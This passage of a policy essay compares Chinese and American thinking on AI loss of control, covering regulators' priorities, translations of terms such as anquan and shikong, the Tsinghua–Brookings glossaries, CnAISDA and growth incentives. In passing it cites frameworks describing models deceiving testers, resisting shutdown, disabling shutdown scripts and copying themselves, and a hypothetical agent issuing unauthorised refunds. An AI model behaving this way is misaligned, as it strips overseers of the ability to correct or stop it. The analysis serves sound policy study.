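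Alvin Wang Graylin found that, despite these warnings, Chinese regulators concentrated in their daily work on keeping politically sensitive or illegal material out of AI output, and paid much less attention to catastrophic misuse or systems beyond human control. Graylin attended the 2026 World AI Conference with Triolo and spoke to people close to the regulatory system, who told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was also largely absent from the priorities of AI laboratories, which mostly treated safety as a matter of following the rules.

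Graylin's finding deserves weight because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and might have hoped to find otherwise. But the finding rests on conversations with an unknown number of unnamed people, and he visited Shanghai in July, before Framework 3.0 and the Qiushi essay came out. He also noted that some Chinese safety institutions were paying more attention to the problem. Triolo, who went to the same conference, thought the old emphasis on public safety and social stability was beginning to change.

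The published standards support Graylin's description. In introducing its translation of TC260's February 2024 requirements, CSET notes that they give detailed guidance on how models should answer questions about Chinese politics and history. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC) then issued a draft national standard on the same subject, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). In a note on its translation, CSET concludes that the draft mainly aimed to stop models generating content the Party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. The final version followed in April 2025. CSET doubted that the government could enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

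Even the launch of Framework 3.0 gave loss of control little prominence. The state media outlet 央广网 explained the framework's main points in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). It quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, who said current governance needed better testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, as well as closer coordination on data security and personal information. Nobody it quotes by name mentions deceptive models, self-improvement or resistance to shutdown.

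Some Chinese officials see foreign AI as the main danger. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That concern can justify building stronger Chinese models as easily as slowing down.

Chinese newspapers have also accused American companies of using fear for their own ends. The Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a Straits Times headline. Yet the same newspaper had reported Anthropic researchers' warnings without dismissing them. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated the opening of that report, which said that AI beyond human control could destroy humanity this decade.

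The two articles can be reconciled. A Chinese editor can accept Anthropic's estimate of the risk from AI and still reject its proposal for a slowdown, suspecting that the American company wants to protect its lead.

### Concern or diplomacy

China has good diplomatic reasons to talk about loss of control. One is fear of exclusion, which Sheehan saw as a possible motive for signing the Bletchley Declaration. Xi gave his 2026 speech to an international audience, the day after 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that China needs to engage with shared international worries if it wants to lead on AI. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

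TC260's frameworks also have an international purpose. TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and has published official English versions. Sheehan and Singer considered this but still concluded that the second framework was written mainly for people inside China. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first framework had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 released the third framework at the same annual cybersecurity event.

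Xi's remarks in his Shanghai speech were fairly general, while a technical guide for Chinese developers and regulators described in detail models deceiving testers and resisting shutdown. The Qiushi essay was also stronger than the speech. This counts against the view that the warnings were mainly for show, because such warnings should be strongest in speeches to foreigners. The evidence is not decisive, because foreigners read both publications and the essay was about global governance.

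The timing fits both readings. Lu says Chinese decision-makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones, and became more concerned as the gap closed. They may have seen real dangers approaching, much as Huawei's Eric Xu predicted Chinese developers would, or they may have realised that a country with leading models has more to gain from appearing responsible.

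The Party also has its own reason to fear uncontrollable AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that a system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Officials could therefore be sincere about the danger but worry mostly about political stability. The measures they chose might then do little about a system trying to deceive its developers.

The evidence suggests that some of the people who advise on and draft Chinese policy are sincerely concerned about loss of control, but that it is not yet a leading priority for enforcement. A rule requiring developers to test models for deception or resistance to shutdown before release would be much stronger evidence of official concern than another speech. Evidence that regulators had held back a successful Chinese model because it failed such a test would be stronger still, but no such case seems to be public.

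## What the Chinese and English terms mean

Chinese leaders have for years called for AI to be *anquan* and *kekong*. Depending on the translator and the context, an English reader may take this as a demand to keep AI under human control, keep out hackers, censor chatbots or use Chinese chips. Six terms cause most of the confusion.

| Chinese term | Literal sense | Usual English | What readers of the English may miss |
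|---|---|---|---|
| *anquan* (安全) | freedom from danger | safety, security | One word covers accidents, attacks and political threats |
| *kekong* (可控) | able to be controlled | controllable | Who should be in control |
| *shikong* (失控) | losing control | loss of control, uncontrolled | What has got out of control |
| *duiqi* (对齐) | lining things up | alignment | Whose values the system should follow |
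| *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险) | survival risk | existential risk | The emphasis on staying alive |
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | general-use AI | AGI, general-purpose AI | How capable the system must be |

### Safety, security or both

Translators into English usually have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. One essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is about "AI safety" and came out of a dialogue on "AI and International Security". The Chinese edition uses *anquan* for both. Wasil and Durgin use "security" in the title of TC260's February 2024 requirements for chatbots, while CSET's translators use "safety".

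The meaning of *anquan* also matters for interpreting companies' commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers largely agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. But Alex Colville concluded in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the pledge probably used *anquan* mainly in the Party's sense, which puts political security first. Ten of the signatories had contributed to national standards that tell developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

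The overlap shows that these companies knew the political meaning, but it doesn't show that they meant only that. An engineer can help write a test for subversive content and also want to test whether a model could help build a weapon. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised government policy instead. These answers are good evidence that the developers follow political rules, but they don't show how the developers treat catastrophic risks.

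Matt Sheehan accepts much of Colville's description of the past. In a 2024 interview with China Media Project, he said that when talking about AI, the Party had mostly used *anquan* to mean political stability and content control, but had begun to use it for potential catastrophes as well. The framework TC260 published in 2025 supports this, since Sheehan and Singer found that it covers both information content and loss of control. The remaining disagreement is about which meaning matters more to the people who enforce the rules.

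### Controllable by whom

*Kekong* does not specify who should have control or over what. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as possible meanings.

Xi Jinping used *kekong* (可控, "controllable") in two senses in a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, summarised in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He first called for "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控) AI hardware and software, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. "Autonomously" here does not mean that the AI controls itself. Later in the speech, he said AI itself should be safe, reliable and controllable. Readers who take every *kekong* in the speech as a warning about rogue machines would therefore misread a policy on hardware and software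 supply as a concern about extinction.

### One phrase, translated twice

Chinese official texts often string together *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), where *kekao* means reliable. A call for AI to be all three could mean either of these:

- "Make sure that AI doesn't endanger people, works dependably and stays under human control."
- "Make sure that AI resists attacks and leaks, works dependably and produces only what its operators allow."

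The first is about rogue systems and the second is about information security. The three words alone can have either meaning, so a translator has to look at the surrounding text.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes two passages from TC260's 2025 framework. In the first, TC260 calls for the evolution of AI technology to be *anquan, kekao, kekong*, and immediately afterwards calls for strict precautions against a loss of control that threatens humanity's survival. In the second, which describes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, TC260 calls for generated content to be *kekong*, *anquan* and compliant, and mentions data leaks and malicious prompts.

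The three-word phrase also appears in a 2022 Chinese government paper on autonomous weapons. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) translates it as "secure, reliable, manageable", though the Chinese edition uses the same words that CSET translated as "safe, reliable and controllable" in Xi's speech.

| Text | Neighbouring words | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
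| 2025 framework, on trustworthy AI | loss of control, human survival | Rogue systems |
| 2025 framework, on filters | data leaks, malicious prompts, compliance | Information security |
| 2022 paper on weapons | international humanitarian law | Lawful human command of weapons |
| Xi's speech, April 2025 | laws, ethics, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Unclear |

Early warning and emergency response would be useful against both a runaway model and a large data breach. The rest of Xi's speech does little to clarify the phrase. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in another DigiChina forum that the official summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The text names no danger near the phrase, so it is poor evidence for either reading.

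### The Tsinghua and Brookings glossaries

CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have tried to clear up such confusion in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. In September 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), the two teams discussed 25 terms that overlapped in their lists and planned a joint glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they soon decided to compare definitions from their own governments' agencies instead, because a shared definition might have been too vague to be useful. In August 2024 they published separate glossaries.

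Colin Kahl, a former US defence official who took part in the dialogue, still called the result a "shared glossary", according to China Daily. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told the newspaper that the point was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

Dong was one of 14 people in the Chinese working group for the 2024 glossary. Most were specialists in international relations or defence, including two retired senior colonels and two professors at the National University of Defense Technology. Only one listed a technical AI department as their affiliation. Brookings thanks its American experts without naming them. The definitions therefore show how security specialists use the words, and AI researchers in either country might use them differently.

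The first glossaries mainly covered weapons and military command. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams turned to AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The last was probably "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry for that term the same day.

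The two sides agree fairly closely on "controllability". For the Chinese group, it means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system, and that a human bears final responsibility. The American definition covers understanding, regulating and managing the system's decisions and output. The Americans use a separate term, "governability", for the ability to switch a system off. Both definitions of controllability are narrower than *kekong* in Chinese policy, which also covers domestic technology and political content.

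"Loss of control" was harder to define. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition of the Chinese term, *shikong*, in Chinese writing on AI. People generally understand it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires. Li proposed that an AI system is out of control if either it fails to operate according to the goals humans intended or people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Brookings defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive people or copy itself.

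Suppose a customer-service agent starts giving unauthorised refunds, and its operator notices and switches it off. Li would count this as loss of control because the agent didn't pursue the intended goal. The American definition probably wouldn't, since the operator could still oversee and stop the agent. This isn't a reliable difference between the two countries, however, because the bill from the American senators Hawley and Blumenthal also includes systems that merely deviate from their operators' rules.

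Li's entry also shows that TC260's 2025 framework applies *shikong* to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, rather than to an AI system. The concern is that terrorists might obtain this knowledge from a model, which could be doing exactly what its user asks. English-speaking researchers would usually call this misuse and treat it separately from loss of control over AI, so a count of Chinese texts that mention *shikong* would combine the two dangers.

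Translation can also make warnings about loss of control harder to find, because a search for "loss of control" misses versions that use other words. In the English version of Li's entry, the *shikong* risks that threaten human survival become "uncontrolled risks", which sounds like any danger that nobody has dealt with. *AI Safety in China #24* quotes the words "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development" from an earlier World Internet Conference report. They are probably a translation of much the same Chinese phrase.

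To make the idea more precise, Li suggested borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it helps organise or plan the group's operations as well as funding or equipping it. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company that equips an AI agent and plans its work would have overall control of the agent, but would not have effective control of a break-in to another company's server that the agent carried out without instructions. But lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for a group's actions. They are less useful for deciding whether anyone could have stopped those actions, which is the main concern in debates about catastrophic AI risk.

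The two published definitions didn't settle what "loss of control" means. Clarifying the terminology was again a focus when more than 40 participants met in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Alignment and existential risk

*Duiqi* is an ordinary word for lining things up, such as text on a page. In AI it means alignment, often in the phrase "value alignment" (*jiazhi duiqi*, 价值对齐). TC260's 2025 framework includes value alignment among the foundations of trustworthy AI, but the passage Li quotes doesn't specify whose values, which could be the user's, humanity's or the Communist Party's. When China Media Project asked a model from Zhipu about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that there was no such process. A developer could count that answer as successful alignment with the values regulators require,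 even if the same model would deceive its developers to avoid being shut down.

Searching for *duiqi* can miss Chinese work on the subject too. A Chinese white paper on AI agents, which Li also quotes, uses a different word for misaligned objectives, *shipei* (失配), or "mismatch".

*Shengcun fengxian* literally means a risk to survival. A Chinese speaker who takes the phrase literally might leave out permanent disempowerment, which the English term includes. That speaker could then give a lower probability than an American with the same expectations. No study seems to have tested whether people do this.

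The American experts' definition is further from the usual English one. Brookings defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. It takes these thresholds from a book on American defence planning in the 1960s. A cyberattack that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a month would count as existential.

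Catastrophic risk has the same thresholds, applied to a single nation. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people, spread evenly around the world, would kill a little over 1% of each country's population. It would fall short of both thresholds unless it also did lasting harm to many survivors or disabled infrastructure. But a disaster that killed 80,000 people in Iceland would be catastrophic, because that is about a fifth of the population. Even in English, therefore, two Americans could agree that AI poses an "existential risk" but have very different events in mind.

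### AGI or general-purpose AI

*Tongyong* describes something in general use, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* could mean AI as capable as a person or just AI with many uses. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview with Zhu Songchun. CSET's translation uses "general purpose AI" for the term because, according to a note, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that they had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misread the abbreviation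 "GAI".

Zhu's interview fits Hannas and Chang's view better than the translator's. The system Zhu wants could complete unlimited tasks and would set its own, which is far more than a chatbot with many uses could do.

Official texts rarely explain the term so fully. After an April 2023 Politburo meeting, GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reported that China's leaders were promoting "general artificial intelligence systems". The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the same term as "AGI". In March 2026, China's new five-year plan called for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Readers of the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued about whether its title was right. The plan mentions the goal alongside AI agents and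 robots, which fits both translations.

This uncertainty has produced opposite accounts of Chinese policy. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reads the term as AGI and concludes that AGI has become an explicit goal. Lu Chuanying, a Tongji University professor and member of the CISS glossary group, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. But Lu's essay appeared three months after the five-year plan, and the collection's Chinese edition uses both *tongyong rengong zhineng* and "AGI" for the essay's subject. Lu probably means that the official documents use the phrase in a weaker sense.

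Much of this dispute may therefore be about what the term means. Chalmers's test would be to ask, without using the term, whether officials have told Chinese developers in any document to build systems as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

### The same trouble in English

"AI safety" can refer to preventing biased hiring software, chatbots that encourage suicide, or human extinction. It can also refer to opposite aims. China Media Project notes that the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to manipulate information as a catastrophic risk. On that view, some of what China's *anquan* standards require is a safety problem.

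The US government has made another English term ambiguous. On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In a federal document, the term can therefore cover software as simple as a spam filter, while the *Statement on Superintelligence* uses almost the same word for the systems it proposes to prohibit.

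The new name could easily mislead Chinese readers. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. A literal Chinese translation would suggest talks about machines far more intelligent than people, when the subject was AI in general. A count of mentions of superintelligence in American official documents would also rise suddenly that September, even if no official's beliefs about AI had changed.

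### How much the words explain

Much of the confusion about policy slogans comes from ambiguous words. They exaggerate some disagreements, such as the one over whether AGI is an official Chinese goal, and make some agreements look firmer than they are. American and Chinese companies can both promise "AI safety" without agreeing on which tests a model must pass, and both governments can endorse "human control" while one of them also means control over what the model says.

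Differences in terminology explain much less of what scientists have said about loss of control, because the clearest warnings describe behaviour. The Beijing red lines refer to AI copying itself without permission and misleading its designers, and TC260's 2026 framework describes models disabling a shutdown script. These could not reasonably be translated as warnings about leaked data. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did. Chinese terminology can't easily explain this difference, because everyone who answered that question read the same definition.

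Even the Chinese and American definitions of loss of control differ mostly over small failures. Only one of them covers the customer-service agent that hands out refunds, but both would cover an agent that deceived its operators and that nobody could shut down.

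## Interviews and policy evidence on development priorities

Chinese and American experts could define their terms the same way, consider a catastrophe equally likely and still disagree about slowing AI development, because they expect to lose different things by waiting. This difference is probably the most common explanation for why China seems calmer about AI. The evidence for it comes mainly from interviews, policy documents and journalism, where people have the most reason to say only what is acceptable around them.

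### The argument from catching up

Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China's leaders hope AI will help with a property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence. Slower development would delay that help and leave China further behind the United States, which already restricts its access to advanced chips. In Jones's model of AI and growth, people who are already rich gain less from further growth relative to what they would lose by dying. A poorer country could therefore reasonably accept a risk that a richer one would refuse.

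A country that is behind in AI can also let the leader face new dangers first. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson called and emailed a dozen specialists on China and AI. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If a lab thinks it has an 80% chance of being able to copy a complete solution, its own safety research matters only in the other 20% of cases. It might then spend far less on safety than an American lab that was equally afraid of losing control of AI. The plan fails if the American solution comes too late or doesn't work on Chinese models.

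This last part of the argument isn't purely about priorities. An engineer who expects Americans to solve the problem will probably also give a lower probability of catastrophe. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask experts in both countries questions like these:

| Question | Answer if Chinese experts see less risk | Answer if delay costs them more | Answer if they can't speak freely |
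|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? (asked anonymously) | Less likely than Americans say | About as likely as Americans say | More likely than they say in public |
| Should developers run safety tests that cost little? | Less support than among Americans | About as much support | More support in private, if the subject is sensitive |
| Should both countries pause together? | Little support | More than for a Chinese pause alone | More support in private |

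No published study seems to have put all three to comparable groups. The existing evidence is more indirect.

### Spreading AI through the economy

In August 2025, the Chinese government set out a plan called AI+ to bring AI into most parts of the economy and society. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that the plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, while Americans interpret every development by asking whether AGI is close.

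Local officials have their own reasons to push the plan. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin reported in his collection with colleagues that regional leaders' superiors assess them on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A new AI factory improves a leader's record on at least three of these, but preventing a catastrophe that might never have happened doesn't improve it on any of them unless superiors give credit for it.

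Companies have followed the same course. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. People who define AGI this way will naturally think about unemployment before extinction.

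Singer describes how groups of technical experts convened by TC260 have been studying the side effects of rapid adoption, including lower demand for labour and emotional dependence on AI companions. They have also considered whether terrorists could misuse models that anyone can download, and whether models could help novices make biological weapons. The AI+ plan calls for assessments of the risk to employment. Singer argues that such problems could arrive sooner if the plan succeeds quickly.

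China's policy of rapid adoption seems to have drawn its experts' attention to harms that adoption would cause, some of them potentially catastrophic. Loss of control is a less obvious consequence of putting AI into factories and hospitals, although TC260's frameworks cover it.

The government will also interrupt the use of AI when it has a clear enough reason. Singer notes that during the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, technology companies had to switch off some AI functions across the country to prevent cheating. This restriction was brief and minor, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would accept a long pause in development, but it does suggest why some people in China feel confident about controlling AI. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which Beijing responds to a rogue AI by shutting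 it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

Someone with that confidence may value growth no more than an American does, and simply believe that the state could stop a dangerous system. That belief is empirical and could be wrong. Switching off a chatbot is easy when its owner cooperates, but stopping a system would be much harder if it had copied itself onto computers abroad or if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

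### How worried scientists founded CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a better test, because its leading figures had stated their fears before the government backed them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study of the association, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The study gives no breakdown of the interviewees.

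After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese scientists and policy scholars wanted a Chinese equivalent. Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival organisations, and some claimed on their websites to represent a Chinese institute. The chosen design avoided picking one of them by joining existing universities, laboratories and government research bodies in a network, CnAISDA, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

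Those involved included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former vice-minister Fu Ying. In Shanghai seven months earlier, Yao had compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and his co-authors conclude that the group's concern about frontier AI is genuine. They think the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

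The association's structure reflects that bargain. When the study came out in June 2025, CnAISDA had no visible budget or staff, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA didn't test models itself, although some of its members did, and it imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. One member was an industrial development centre with little history in AI safety, which may have been included to represent developers' interests. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in English.

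CnAISDA's founders took the danger seriously enough to circulate a document at its launch calling for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. But they lacked the power to make safety the government's first priority, or perhaps the wish to try. CnAISDA is therefore good evidence that concern about these risks can coexist with a growth-first policy, but it is better evidence of the limits on Chinese experts' influence than of how they would weigh growth themselves.

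The history of Chinese regulation supports the same distinction. Singer and colleagues report that in 2023, as the economy struggled after the COVID-19 lockdowns, the government softened its draft rules on generative AI to give development and safety equal emphasis. They also report that Chinese researchers did more work on catastrophic risks in the same period. One would not expect official enthusiasm for growth and research on catastrophic risks to increase together if that enthusiasm simply reflected a belief that AI was safe.

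### What people at Chinese labs say

AI developers in China appear less worried than CnAISDA's founders. In the labs Graylin described, safety mostly meant following the rules, which developers already found burdensome. He doesn't name the labs.

Several of the people he spoke to blamed the United States for the shortage of testing. They argued that American export controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power, and that a lab with little to spare will evaluate its models less thoroughly. If the US government really cared about safety, they said, it would let Chinese labs have more chips.

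The claim is plausible, since running a model through thousands of tests uses chips that could otherwise train or serve it. But the people making it wanted the controls lifted, and labs could use any extra chips entirely to build stronger models. A lab that uses 1% of its computing power for safety tests could double them without new chips by raising that share to 2%. To show that scarcity is the real obstacle, a lab would need to publish how it divides its computing power and how that division changes when supply improves. Even if Graylin's interviewees are right, they are describing a tradeoff between safety testing and other uses of chips, so the explanation is partly about priorities.

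The journalist Liza Lin (2026) spoke with an unstated number of Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists for *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), an article in the Austrian outlet Jetzt. They said they were well aware of existential risks from AI, but they saw loss of control as a specifically American problem for the time being and were much more concerned with catching up. Lin found that many in the industry agreed with Huawei's Eric Xu that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to create the dangers Americans fear.

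These engineers seem to believe that today's Chinese models pose a lower risk, and also to value progress highly. Neither view implies a low estimate of the risk from future systems, which most of the surveys asked about.

A Chinese model as capable as the American ones would test both Xu's view and the explanation that the two sides have different priorities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers how Beijing will react when a Chinese lab matches Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability led the White House to tighten control over new American models. Tang Jie of Zhipu predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese lab would match Mythos before the end of the year. If Chinese engineers then describe the same dangers as their American counterparts but still want to go faster, different priorities would be the better explanation.

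Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has already taken a similar position. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, making him one of eleven known signers of the American letters in mainland China. In 2025, without renouncing the pause, he argued for speeding up defences against AI's dangers rather than slowing down capabilities. He said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. Elsewhere he called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. The academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research.

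The Qiushi essay also warned about AI's risks but, as Thibodeau points out, didn't call for a slowdown. One scientist and one essay can't represent Chinese expert opinion, but they do show that Chinese experts and officials who oppose slowing down don't necessarily think AI is safe.

### The same test for Americans

Competition with China is prominent among American experts' priorities. Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. Someone who accepts this argument can think catastrophe likely and still favour building faster. Thompson adds that very intelligent people in the AI industry often admit they aren't experts on China before giving their views on it.

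Part of the argument depends on how much a Chinese lead would matter. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep going whatever the other does. But he doubted that superintelligence would let China disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities and dominate the United States permanently, and said that nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept. Americans who share his doubt have less to fear from a pause, even if their estimate of the risk from AI itself hasn't changed.

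Some of those who stressed the Chinese threat stood to profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative government contracts. The executives' financial interest makes their testimony weak evidence of what disinterested experts thought, though it doesn't prove that they were insincere or that lobbying caused the increase.

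Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although they seem to face the fiercest pressure from one another. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, largely in the hope of reaching AGI. An executive who has raised money by promising AGI has a strong reason to oppose any delay, wherever the competitors are.

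The same people can also gain from sounding alarmed. Investors can take a warning that a product might threaten humanity as a sign that it is powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to follow than for a small one. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A prospectus is supposed to disclose risks, and a company that omits one can be sued, so even a sceptical board might have approved that passage.

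The American government does not rank safety first either. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA launched, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The head of the US AI Safety Institute had resigned shortly after the change of president. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Singer and colleagues note that it kept many of its functions. In both countries at that time, specialists who worried about catastrophe were advising governments that cared more about economic opportunity. The contrast between worried Americans and growth-minded Chinese comes partly from comparing American scientists with Chinese officials.

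### What it costs to speak

Chinese experts face limits that American experts do not. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that the lack of public resistance to AI in China reflects control rather than consent. She describes how the Communist Party has dismantled the kinds of organisations that might turn private worry into public pressure. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, parents and environmental campaigners all challenge AI companies, often in court. China allows no independent unions, and its government has crushed independent advocacy groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers.

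Individuals have also faced consequences for criticism. After the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned that mass surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, withdrew from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. Separately, executives of the AI company Manus could not leave China while the government investigated the company's sale to Meta.

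None of these people got into trouble for predicting an AI catastrophe. Lao criticised state surveillance, Ma criticised regulators, and the Manus case concerned a foreign takeover. Chinese media have carried warnings about extinction, including the Global Times report that Cowhig translated, and Yao gave his warning at a major official conference. Other complaints about AI are riskier to voice. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites' attacks on machines. Yaqiu Wang says that censors have also removed articles calling for access to foreign AI tools, but that people can often discuss job losses and scams if they present them as matters of responsible governance.

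On this evidence, it is probably dangerous in China to say that the state's own plans are wrong. Experts can warn that AI might escape human control, especially if they propose international cooperation as the remedy, but saying that China should therefore stop building frontier models would contradict national policy. They might well give the warning but withhold the call to stop, which would make them appear to care more about growth than they do.

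Suspicion of American motives makes a slowdown even harder to support. Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI in Beijing, told Lin that Dario Amodei's proposal for China to slow down at the frontier looks hypocritical from China, because the export controls he supports are already holding the country back. Ng works on AI safety and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, so at least some people who take the danger seriously share this objection. After the Global Times's "Cold War" accusation, a Chinese scientist who backed a slowdown might look like an ally of a foreign competitor. Suspicion can also affect how people judge the risk, since readers who think American companies are exaggerating will discount the incidents they report.

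Incentives can also make Chinese experts sound more worried than they are. Zhang Bo, who has warned for years that AI is unreliable, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts may also speak about safety to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. It considers this most likely when their engagement is recent and thin, so the motive is less likely to explain Yao's and Zeng's warnings, which are long-standing and substantial.

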